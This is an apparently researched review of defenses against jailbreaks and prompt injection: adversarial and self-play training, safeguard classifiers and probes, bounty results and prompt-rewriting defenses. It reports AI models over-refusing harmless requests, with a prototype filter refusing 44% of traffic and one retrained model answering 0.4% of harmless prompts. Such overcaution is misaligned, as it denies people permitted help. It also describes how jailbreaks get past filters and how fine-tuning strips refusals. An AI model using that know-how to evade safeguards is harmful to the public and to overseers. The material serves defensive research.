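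That hope was partly justified, but the retrained models also refused many more harmless prompts. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* that latent adversarial training made Llama 3.1 8B almost completely safe by their measures, but the share of harmless XSTest prompts it answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the share fell from 94.8% to 55.2%. Hu and colleagues measured a smaller drop on Llama 3 8B, from 66.0% to 44.4%, so the size of the drop depends heavily on the model and the training settings.

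### Learning the wording but not the mechanism

Hu and colleagues suspected that adversarial training was failing on ordinary language. A retrained model might refuse an elaborate optimized string but answer the same request after a simple rewording. To cover more of the wordings people might use, they used another language model to write 1,000 natural-sounding prompts for each of 100 harmful requests and kept the 16 that worked best. They then trained on these prompts and added worst-case changes to the vectors that represent the text.

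The table shows some of their results for Llama 3 8B. The mixed method trains on optimized strings as well as numerical changes. In the column "Any of five attacks", a request counts as broken if at least one of the five attacks succeeded on it.

| Training | Optimized strings | Natural-sounding prompts | Any of five attacks | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
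| Latent adversarial training | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Mixed method | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Training on generated prompts | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

All three methods nearly eliminated jailbreaks that used optimized strings, so testing only those would have made the problem look almost solved. Only training on generated prompts did much to reduce natural-language jailbreaks. It raised false refusals by roughly 20 percentage points, about as much as the other methods did. Its success on natural-sounding prompts is less surprising than it looks, because the test prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts.

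Training on more jailbreak variants helped, provided that the variants worked. Increasing the number of effective prompts per request from one to 16 reduced the success rate of natural-sounding attacks from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts left the success rate at 61%, which was worse than training on one effective prompt. A retraining loop therefore gains little from generating variants without checking that they still succeed.

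Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far generated prompts can mislead a developer. If no loss exceeds *M* in size, and the generated prompts differ from real ones by ε on average (in total variation, a standard distance between distributions), then

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

where *R* is the average worst-case loss. With *M* = 1 and ε = 0.1, the two averages differ by at most 0.2. The bound explains why realistic variants should help, but it can't certify a model, because measuring ε would require knowing the real distribution.

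A defense may need fewer examples if it acts on something that many jailbreaks have in common. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads. It blocked 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, and 96.6% when its training data included jailbreaks with optimized strings or human-written templates. These results fit the evidence that optimized strings work by taking over attention. The defense also refused about 10% of the harmless prompts in a test of false refusals.

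Another approach is to train a model to process a jailbroken request as it would the same request without the jailbreak. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tested this on five open-weight models. Fixed jailbreak templates succeeded on 12.2% to 73.5% of requests before training and 0% to 11.2% after. The requests were new to the models, but a test with fixed templates shows little about resistance to templates not yet written.

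Ordinary tests can also miss a weakness that appears later in the answer. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model that always opens with a refusal looks safe, even if it has never learned to stop a harmful answer it has already begun. Qi and colleagues described this problem as shallow safety training, and adversarial training can reproduce it.

### Hardening Gemini

The Gemini project shows that testing on old attacks can be misleading. Shi and colleagues first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks made for Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on the retrained Gemini 2.5. The team then made new attacks against each model, using one method that produces random-looking strings and two that produce readable text. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

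| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable text, method A | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Readable text, method B | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random-looking strings | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Random-looking strings almost stopped working, even with a tool that the training had left out. But the best readable attack on the calendar tool remained nearly as effective as before. Shi and colleagues suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability partly offset the training, since a model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better. Their tests used the same attack methods as the training, so the results don't show whether the training protects against new methods.

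The retraining did not noticeably reduce the model's general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard of user preferences, and the team rejects the belief that adversarial training always makes models worse. Their defended answers came from Gemini itself and completed the user's task, which may explain why they avoided the losses seen in the jailbreak studies. Adding the written warning to the retrained model cut the success rate of the most successful attack from 94.6% to 6.2%, so the team recommends retraining as one of several layers of defense.

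### Training an attacker and a defender together

A fixed collection of attacks goes out of date as soon as the model learns to resist it. In self-play training, an attacker model keeps producing new attacks while the defender learns from them. Liu and colleagues used one model in both roles. They express the game as

$$\min_{\pi_A}\max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(a,d)\big]$$

where the attacker's strategy *π*_A produces a prompt *a*, the defender's strategy *π*_D produces a response *d*, and *r* scores the exchange from −1 (harmful) to 1 (safe and helpful). A plain refusal scores 0. The defender can therefore guarantee itself 0 by refusing everything. At an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, no prompt can push the score below 0, so the scoring model considers every response safe. Real training doesn't reach an exact equilibrium, and the guarantee is only as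 good as the scoring model.

Half of the 26,000 starting prompts were harmless, to discourage the defender from refusing everything. The attacker made these look dangerous and won points if the defender refused them. The defender scored highest by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

The team trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On one large set of jailbreak prompts, training on fixed attacks cut Qwen 2.5 14B's rate of harmful answers from 74.2% to 50.5%, and self-play cut it to 37.2%. On a set of "Do Anything Now" templates, both kinds of training cut the rate from 21.7% to between 10% and 11%. Self-play seems to help most with attacks that are not already well known. XSTest compliance rose from 95.6% to 96.3%. The trained model was still far from secure, since an attack spread over several conversation turns succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

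Training the attacker alone against a fixed defender worked badly. The attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play, where both sides are trained. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that training both sides is difficult because each must improve in several ways at once.

### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI applied this approach on a much larger scale for Atlas. It trained an attacker with access to the agent's private reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outside attackers. The attacks it found also led to changes in monitoring and in the agent's written instructions. OpenAI published no success rates and said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

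*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker model of the same name, which started from GPT-5.5 and trained against many defenders at once. Its training used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model. The defenders earned rewards for resisting an attack and completing their original task, and a separate check withheld the attacker's reward if it broke the scenario's rules. The attacker tended to settle on a few tactics when it trained against only one defender, but using several with different weaknesses kept its attacks varied.

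In scenarios it had not trained on, GPT-Red found working attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026). OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's message tries to override the developer's instructions.

Harder tests qualify that figure. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also left whole datasets and all coding-agent tasks out of the training. The test attacks were hidden in files and tool outputs, and the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of them. Some of the failures may be scoring errors. OpenAI reports that the training did not affect general abilities and that tests for excessive refusals found no problem.

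### From prompt injection to jailbreaks

Most of the strongest recent results, including those for Gemini, Atlas and GPT-5.6, are for prompt injection. Liu and colleagues show that the same training method can also be used against jailbreaks. Overfitting to known attacks is a problem in both settings, and the success rates measured on prompt injection do not apply to jailbreaks.

In a prompt injection, the model can stay safe by continuing with the user's task, and a program can often check whether the model sent the data or made the purchase that the attacker wanted. In a jailbreak, the harmful task comes from the user, and the model has to decide whether to help. Many legitimate requests in biology or computer security resemble harmful ones, so training against jailbreaks is more likely to cause false refusals. Jailbreaks may also be easier for the attacker. Shi and colleagues note that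 a jailbreak can succeed with any of many unsafe answers, while the injections they studied had to produce one exact action.

GPT-Red trained on some jailbreaks, though Wallace and colleagues say it trained less on them than on prompt injection. They used a scoring guide to rate how close each answer came to the most harmful possible one, and they rejected attacks that already contained the harmful information and only asked the model to rework it. Their results for GPT-5.6 cover only prompt injection. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tested the model together with its filters, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much GPT-Red contributed.

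### Forgetting earlier fixes

A model that is retrained on new jailbreaks for years must also keep resisting the old ones. A neural network uses the same parameters for many tasks, so training on new attacks can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Wang and colleagues reduce forgetting of earlier attacks by starting each round from the original model, rather than the latest version, and training on the accumulated successful attacks. This repeats earlier training, and the training set grows each round. *COPA* (2026), a defense against prompt injection, updates the latest version but replays stored examples from earlier attacks, prioritizing those the model still handles badly.

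General abilities can decline in the same way. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that repeated safety training of all the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B severely reduced its score on a test of general knowledge. Training a small set of added parameters in each round instead gave steadier gains in safety and left performance stable. Each release therefore has to pass the regression tests for all earlier fixes as well as the tests for the newest one.

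### Models that nobody can recall

All of these methods assume that the developer can replace the model people use. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't change that copy. The developer can publish a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one, where every jailbreak that worked before still works. They can also test new jailbreaks on their own computers, where the developer can't see logs or close their accounts.

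Anyone with a copy of a model can also retrain it to make it safer or less safe. Liu and colleagues applied self-play to a Llama 3.1 8B model that had lost its safety training, and cut its rate of harmful answers to one set of jailbreak prompts from 99.1% to 24.0%. An attacker can instead fine-tune a safe model to remove its refusals, and then doesn't need a jailbreak.

Researchers have tried to make models resist such fine-tuning. *MetaDefense* (2025) tested five earlier defenses of this kind on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Attacks succeeded 54% to 65% of the time after 20 passes through the attacker's data. After 100 passes, the rate was 69% to 75%, about the same as for a model with no defense (74%). *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why these defenses erode as training continues. MetaDefense's own method held the attack success rate to 2.4%, but it depends on checks before and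 while the model writes an answer, and someone running their own copy could probably skip those checks.

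## Retraining the filters around the model

When a developer discovers a new jailbreak, it can retrain a safeguard classifier instead of the main model. The classifier is often much smaller and has only one job, so updating it is faster and can't damage the main model's other abilities. But the update can make the classifier block more harmless requests. Because nearly all requests are harmless, even a very low rate of these mistakes affects many people.

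### Why developers retrain a filter

A retrained main model has to pass regression tests for everything it could do before. Updating a filter avoids this because the filter only decides whether an exchange goes through, and the model answers the remaining requests exactly as before. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once, each for a specific kind of harm, so it should be able to update one without changing the others. For example, when the company brought back Fable 5 in mid-2026, it added a classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique at issue "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

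Sharma and colleagues turned to filters partly because, in early experiments, what a model learned from fine-tuning on successful attacks did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to computer code.

A filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in which Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors.

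### Updating a filter from a few jailbreaks

In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested how quickly a filter can adapt. They argued that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and block each one soon after it appears, because no defense stops every jailbreak. They noted that people had publicly broken some of the strongest defenses within hours of release.

The method assumes that the developer can recognize a harmful answer after the user has received it, but not in time to stop it. A thorough check may be too slow or too expensive to run while the model is writing, especially if a person has to do it. Anthropic similarly uses real-time classifiers to block harmful exchanges and more powerful offline ones to find likely jailbreaks. It also invites security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs.

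Once the developer has a successful jailbreak, a language model writes many variants that keep the jailbreak's style but ask for something else. Peng and colleagues call this step proliferation. The developer mixes the variants with harmless requests, trains the filter to tell them apart, and then adjusts the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks a request. Peng and colleagues chose a threshold meant to keep the refusal rate the same as before the update.

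The researchers tested the method on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind the input filter Llama Guard 2. The attacks used six known jailbreak strategies. For each strategy, they retrained the filter with as few as one successful example, from which a language model tried to generate 1,000 variants. They then tested the filter on new requests that used the same strategies and on modified strategies that were not in its training data.

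With one example per strategy, retraining cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% for the known versions and 93.6% for the modified ones. The team also had a language model write text patterns to match the jailbreaks. These patterns cut the success rate of the known versions more than 15-fold. They lost much more of their effect on the modified versions than retraining did, which is unsurprising because a pattern matches particular wording.

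Across both kinds of test, the attack success rate was 12% against a filter retrained without variants and about 1.3% against one retrained with the full set. In the run without variants, the researchers repeated the original example until the training set was just as large, so the improvement came from variety rather than more training. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, but less consistently.

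These results date from 2024, and the tests were fairly easy. The modified attacks varied strategies that the filter had already trained on, so the study doesn't show how it would handle an entirely new strategy. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know about the method might design jailbreaks to evade it. The retrained filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, but this may be partly because its training and the test used chats from the same dataset.

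Rapid response also requires at least one jailbreak to succeed first. That may be acceptable when an attacker needs help with many steps, because the developer has time to act before the attacker finishes. It offers little protection when a single answer can cause serious damage.

### From written rules to a filter

Rapid response relies on jailbreaks that people have already used. With Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic introduced in early 2025, the developer can train the filter before an attack appears, because the process starts from a written description of what to block.

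The description, called a constitution, lists allowed and forbidden subjects in ordinary language. The version for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry and forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. Sharma and colleagues consider the list of allowed subjects essential for limiting false refusals.

A helpful-only model then writes requests that cover all the subjects, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Next, software augments the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks without changing their meaning. A language model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of existing ones. Finally, the team adds a large pool of harmless material, which it collected from contractors rather than from customers' chats. To cover a new danger, the developer can edit the rules and generate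 the data again.

The output classifier has a harder task than the input classifier, because it has to judge an answer before the answer is complete. Its prediction at each token is the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful. For an answer of *T* tokens, its training minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{next token}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}(y,\,p_t)$$

where *y* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, and *p*ₜ is the estimate from the first *t* tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is −log *p*ₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − *p*ₜ) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes cost the most. The first term makes the classifier continue to predict ordinary text, which keeps it from specializing too narrowly.

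The estimate combines the classifier's current score *s*ₜ with its highest score so far:

$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{k\le t}s_k$$

If the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2, the highest scores so far are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8. This running maximum matches how the filter works, because a lower score later can't restart an answer the filter has stopped. But training on the maximum adjusts only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. The team therefore started with *ω* at 0 and raised it gradually to 1.

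### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype in a bounty program on HackerOne. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively participated. Each tried to find a single jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for a reward of up to $15,000. The participants knew how the system worked, and for most of the program they could submit a second attempt after learning which answers had passed.

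To judge the answers, the team first had helpful-only models answer the same questions and listed the key information in those answers. A language model then scored each participant's answers against the list. An answer passed if it scored at least half the helpful-only models' average.

Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. No report succeeded on all ten questions, and nine succeeded on more than six. When the team required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report succeeded on more than five. The reports that did well often relied on flaws in the scoring rather than in the filters, because a very long answer could earn points without being much help.

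One report seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak. The team then found a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. The classifier worked correctly, but the product still released harmful text, so testers need to attack the whole product, not just its filter.

The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. Its success shows that a very strict filter can withstand a long attack by skilled people, but does not show whether a filter that refuses few enough requests to be usable could do the same.

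The team then built a more practical version from a smaller model, with more allowed subjects and new thresholds. This version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That is 19 more refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that Sharma and colleagues note was not statistically significant. The 0.38-point increase is for a filter that covered only chemical weapons. With rules for all the subjects in the bounty program, the same method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

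In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four participants passed all eight, all of them in the last two days. One of the four had found a universal jailbreak, and another had found one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

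The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have retrained them and investigated users who kept triggering them. The result suggests that a fixed filter may hold for only a few days against hundreds of motivated people, so it matters how quickly filters are updated.

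### Constitutional Classifiers++

Further testing found jailbreaks that exploited the separation between input and output classifiers by making an answer look harmless unless it was read together with the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and then, as the model writes its answer, checks the answer in the context of the prompt.

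Disguising a harmful exchange makes the model's answers less accurate, and so less useful to the attacker. On a test of graduate-level science questions, two jailbreak methods of this general kind lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The large difference between the two worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find other methods that reduce accuracy less.

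The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computing than the older design. To reduce the cost, the team built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. If the two classifiers cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per exchange and the first flags a share *f*, the average cost is

$$c=c_1+f\,c_2$$

In Anthropic's cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger second one and flagged about 10% of traffic. The average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of it, so reducing that stage's compute was the best way to save more.

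The final system's first stage is a probe, which calculates a weighted sum of activations the main model has already produced, so it needs very little extra computing. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Training the probe posed a problem, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin identically, but only one becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50% estimate for the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. The team instead weighted the loss at each token by

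$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\bar z_k/\tau}}$$

where *z̄*ₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and *τ* is 1. If two positions have average scores of 2 and −2, they get about 98% and 2% of the weight. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening as harmless with almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs a lot. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer.

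The probe escalates about 5.5% of exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In tests on existing jailbreaks, this kind of combination worked better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

The table compares the designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. A high-risk jailbreak is one that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded answer.

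| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Four of the 13 jailbreaks found against the oldest design were universal, meaning they got the model to answer all eight questions at the same level of detail. Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding them. The exchange classifier had one universal jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Nobody found one for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

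The counts are small, however. The final system had one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries. At the oldest design's rate, that many queries would produce about 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of one or none, so the final system's result is weak evidence on its own. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, which makes a real improvement more likely. The test questions and bounty rules also changed between rounds, so the designs did not face identical tests.

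Participants in the bounty program found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the program did, after substantial effort and with automated tools. Such a jailbreak could also be found for the final system.

The reduction in computing is much clearer. The final system needs 3.5% as much computing as the oldest design in the comparison, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4.

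Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% for the final system. The drop is about 32% when compared with the older design in the table, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. The exchange classifier and the cascade refused slightly less than the final system. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of the refused queries may have been real attacks, in which case the false-refusal rate is lower.

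### When nearly all traffic is harmless

A false-refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but its effect depends on how rare harmful requests are. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. (These numbers are invented for the example.) If *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *t* the share of those that the filter blocks, and *f* the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then Bayes' theorem gives

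$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{blocked})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

The filter correctly blocks 95 requests a day, whatever its false-refusal rate. The table shows how many harmless requests it blocks as well.

| False-refusal rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

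If the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, more than 98% of the requests it blocks are harmless. For about half of its blocks to be correct, it could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000. Raising *t*, the share of attacks caught, from 95% to 100% would hardly change this proportion, since it adds only five correct blocks a day.

Small false-refusal rates also add up for individual users. Someone who sends 20 requests a day sends 7,300 a year. If each had a 0.05% chance of being wrongly refused, that person would have about a 97% chance of at least one false refusal in a year. In practice, some topics draw more false refusals than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase on questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.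 A working chemist may therefore run into the filter repeatedly even if most people never notice it.

A cascade helps because the first stage can flag many harmless requests without refusing them. If the probe escalates 5.5% of the 10 million requests, the second classifier checks 550,000. At a final refusal rate of 0.05% of all requests, it lets more than 99% of those 550,000 through.

Monitoring after the answer can tolerate more false alarms for the same reason. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic that asks Claude to assess the safety of the conversation after each response. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Blocking at that rate would stop about 100,000 harmless requests a day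 in the example. But self-assessment gives each conversation a priority score for human review, so reviewers can start with the most serious cases. According to Zhang and colleagues, it has also revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers.

The 78% and 94% measure agreement with another classifier, not with the truth. A conversation that both systems missed would not affect either figure.

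### Other filters in 2026

Google also studied probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which found that they complement separate classifiers in detecting cyber misuse. But both kinds of filter still have difficulty with distribution shift, in which real inputs differ from the training data. A new style of jailbreak is a shift of this kind, so filters that use less compute still need retraining. The study monitored only inputs, and some of its results had error bars too large for it to recommend one design.

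OpenAI also uses a cascade, but according to Cunningham and colleagues its first stage looks for dangerous topics, such as biology, rather than jailbreak attempts. OpenAI lists a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users, and trust-based access among its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, still includes blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's layers of protection. However, OpenAI credits new safety training for GPT-6 Astra's greater resistance to jailbreaks, so the company is improving the main model as well as the system around it.

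Other researchers have automated more of the update process. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes six rounds of updates to a 1.7-billion-parameter filter in a live product. Each round begins when the system confirms a new jailbreak technique or a harmful subject that the filter doesn't cover, and three AI agents then produce the next version. The six rounds covered three techniques and three subjects. The researchers also released test sets for all six threats, because the usual benchmarks are mostly fixed, so a filter can score well on them and still miss newer attacks.

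*DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a filter on examples from an attacker model that also keeps changing, rather than waiting for jailbreaks to appear in use. The filter caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe material across nine benchmarks, more than any other filter compared. This measure, called recall, doesn't count false refusals.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates the collections of known jailbreaks and harmful responses that the filter uses, and can do so weekly or monthly without human help. It searches for new public datasets and uses their popularity as a rough guide to quality. Jailbreaks that attackers keep private won't appear in popular datasets, so for those the system depends on feedback from its own detections.

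## Rewriting prompts by a fixed rule

A developer can also defend a model by prompt rewriting, which changes the user's text before it reaches the model and leaves the model and its filters as they are. Early versions rely on the fact that an optimized string suppresses refusal only because of its exact characters or tokens, so a change that keeps the meaning of the request may destroy the string's effect. The simplest rewriters apply the same rule to every prompt, without first checking whether it contains a jailbreak. They also work with models whose parameters are secret.

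### Paraphrasing and retokenization

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested two rewriting rules on prompts containing the kind of meaningless string that Zou and colleagues had just published. Under the first rule, GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased each prompt in at most 100 tokens, and the target model saw only the paraphrase. The paraphrase usually restated the harmful request and dropped the string, so the target model could recognize the request and refuse it.

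The second rule, retokenization, keeps the text but splits it into different tokens. Many tokenizers start from single characters or bytes and merge common neighbors into longer tokens. Jain and colleagues skipped a random share of these merges, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". They expected this to break up the token combinations that a jailbreak string depends on. It should disrupt ordinary text less, because training data contains many misspelled and oddly divided words.

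The table shows attack success rates from Jain and colleagues. For retokenization, they skipped 40% of the merges and averaged four runs.

| Model | Plain harmful request | With string | With string, paraphrased | With string, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 5% | 79% | 5% | 52% |
| Guanaco 7B | 31% | 96% | 33% | 52% |
| Alpaca 7B | 95% | 96% | 88% | not tested |

Paraphrasing lowered the attack success rates on Vicuna and Guanaco to about the rates for harmful requests without an adversarial string. It can hardly do better, because the target model still has to refuse the paraphrased request. Paraphrasing made little difference for Alpaca, which answered nearly every harmful request even without a string. Alpaca's rate fell slightly, to 88%, because GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt.

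Retokenization worked less well, and on another model, Falcon 7B, the attack's success rate rose from 70% to 78%. Retokenization also raised the share of plain harmful requests that Vicuna answered from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse harmful requests in their usual tokens and refuse them less reliably when the tokens are unusual. This resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, except that here the defense creates the unfamiliar input.

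### Random changes and a vote

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses the same fragility but doesn't need a second language model to rewrite the prompt. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The target model answers every copy, and a judge decides which answers are jailbroken. The user receives one of the answers that match the majority verdict.

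A small example shows what the vote adds. Suppose a string has 20 characters and stops working if two or more of them change, and each character changes independently with probability 10%. The string survives in one copy if no character changes or exactly one does:

$$s=0.9^{20}+20\times 0.1\times 0.9^{19}\approx 0.122+0.270\approx 0.39$$

With 11 independent copies, the jailbreak wins the vote only if the string survives in at least six:

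$$P(\text{jailbreak wins})=\sum_{t=6}^{11}\binom{11}{t}s^t(1-s)^{11-t}\approx 0.23$$

The vote therefore lowers the attacker's chance from 39% to 23%. It helps only because the string fails in most copies. The table shows the same calculation for other rates of change.

| Chance that each character changes | String survives in one copy | Jailbreak wins a vote of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 96% |
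| 10% | 39% | 23% |
| 20% | 7% | 0.004% |

At 5%, the vote makes things worse, because a majority vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely in a single copy. Adding copies would help the attacker. The defender needs enough random changes to break the string more than half the time, but few enough that the model can still read the request.

Robey and colleagues call a string *k*-unstable if it fails whenever at least *k* of its characters change (*k* = 2 in the example). Their own formula is slightly more complicated because the method changes characters anywhere in the prompt, and only some of them fall within the string. The formula gives a guaranteed success rate for the defense, provided the string is *k*-unstable.

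Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this condition rarely holds. On Llama 2 7B, the success rate fell gradually as more characters changed, roughly following

$$\text{ASR}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

The curve drops below 5% at six changed characters but never reaches zero. The paper therefore replaces the strict condition with a weaker one, in which a string with *k* or more changes may still work with a small probability ε. Even a small ε can noticeably weaken the guarantee. If ε were 5% in the example, the string would survive in 42% of copies instead of 39%, and the jailbreak would win the vote about 30% of the time instead of 23%.

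In tests, SmoothLLM nevertheless worked very well against attack strings. With no defense, the strings succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When Robey and colleagues replaced random characters and used more than six copies of the prompt, both rates fell below 1%. Using only two copies, with 10% of the characters replaced, reduced the rate on Vicuna to 13.9%, because the attack had to succeed on both copies to get a majority.

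Heavier changes also made the results harder to measure. At high rates, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted this reply as a successful jailbreak.

### Guessing the request from the answer

*Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) proposes back-translation, which rewrites the prompt without using the attacker's text. The target model first answers the original prompt, but the user does not yet see the answer. If the answer is not a refusal, a second model infers a request that could have produced it, and the target model answers that request. If the target model refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

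The guessed request is usually short and plain, because the second model never receives the jailbreak. If the held-back answer explains how to commit a crime, the guess will probably be a direct request for those instructions, which the target model has learned to refuse. For a harmless prompt, the user receives the same answer the model would have given anyway.

A bad guess could lead to a false refusal. The researchers therefore check how well the guessed request *S*′ accounts for the first *N* tokens of the answer *O*:

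$$\ell=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(O_i\mid S',O_1,\dots,O_{i-1})$$

The defense ignores the guess if ℓ is below −2, which means the geometric mean of the token probabilities is below about 14%. On Vicuna 13B, this check raised the average rating of answers to harmless prompts from 6.11 to 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.80 for the undefended model.

The table shows attack success rates from Wang and colleagues, who made each jailbreak against an undefended model and then added the defenses.

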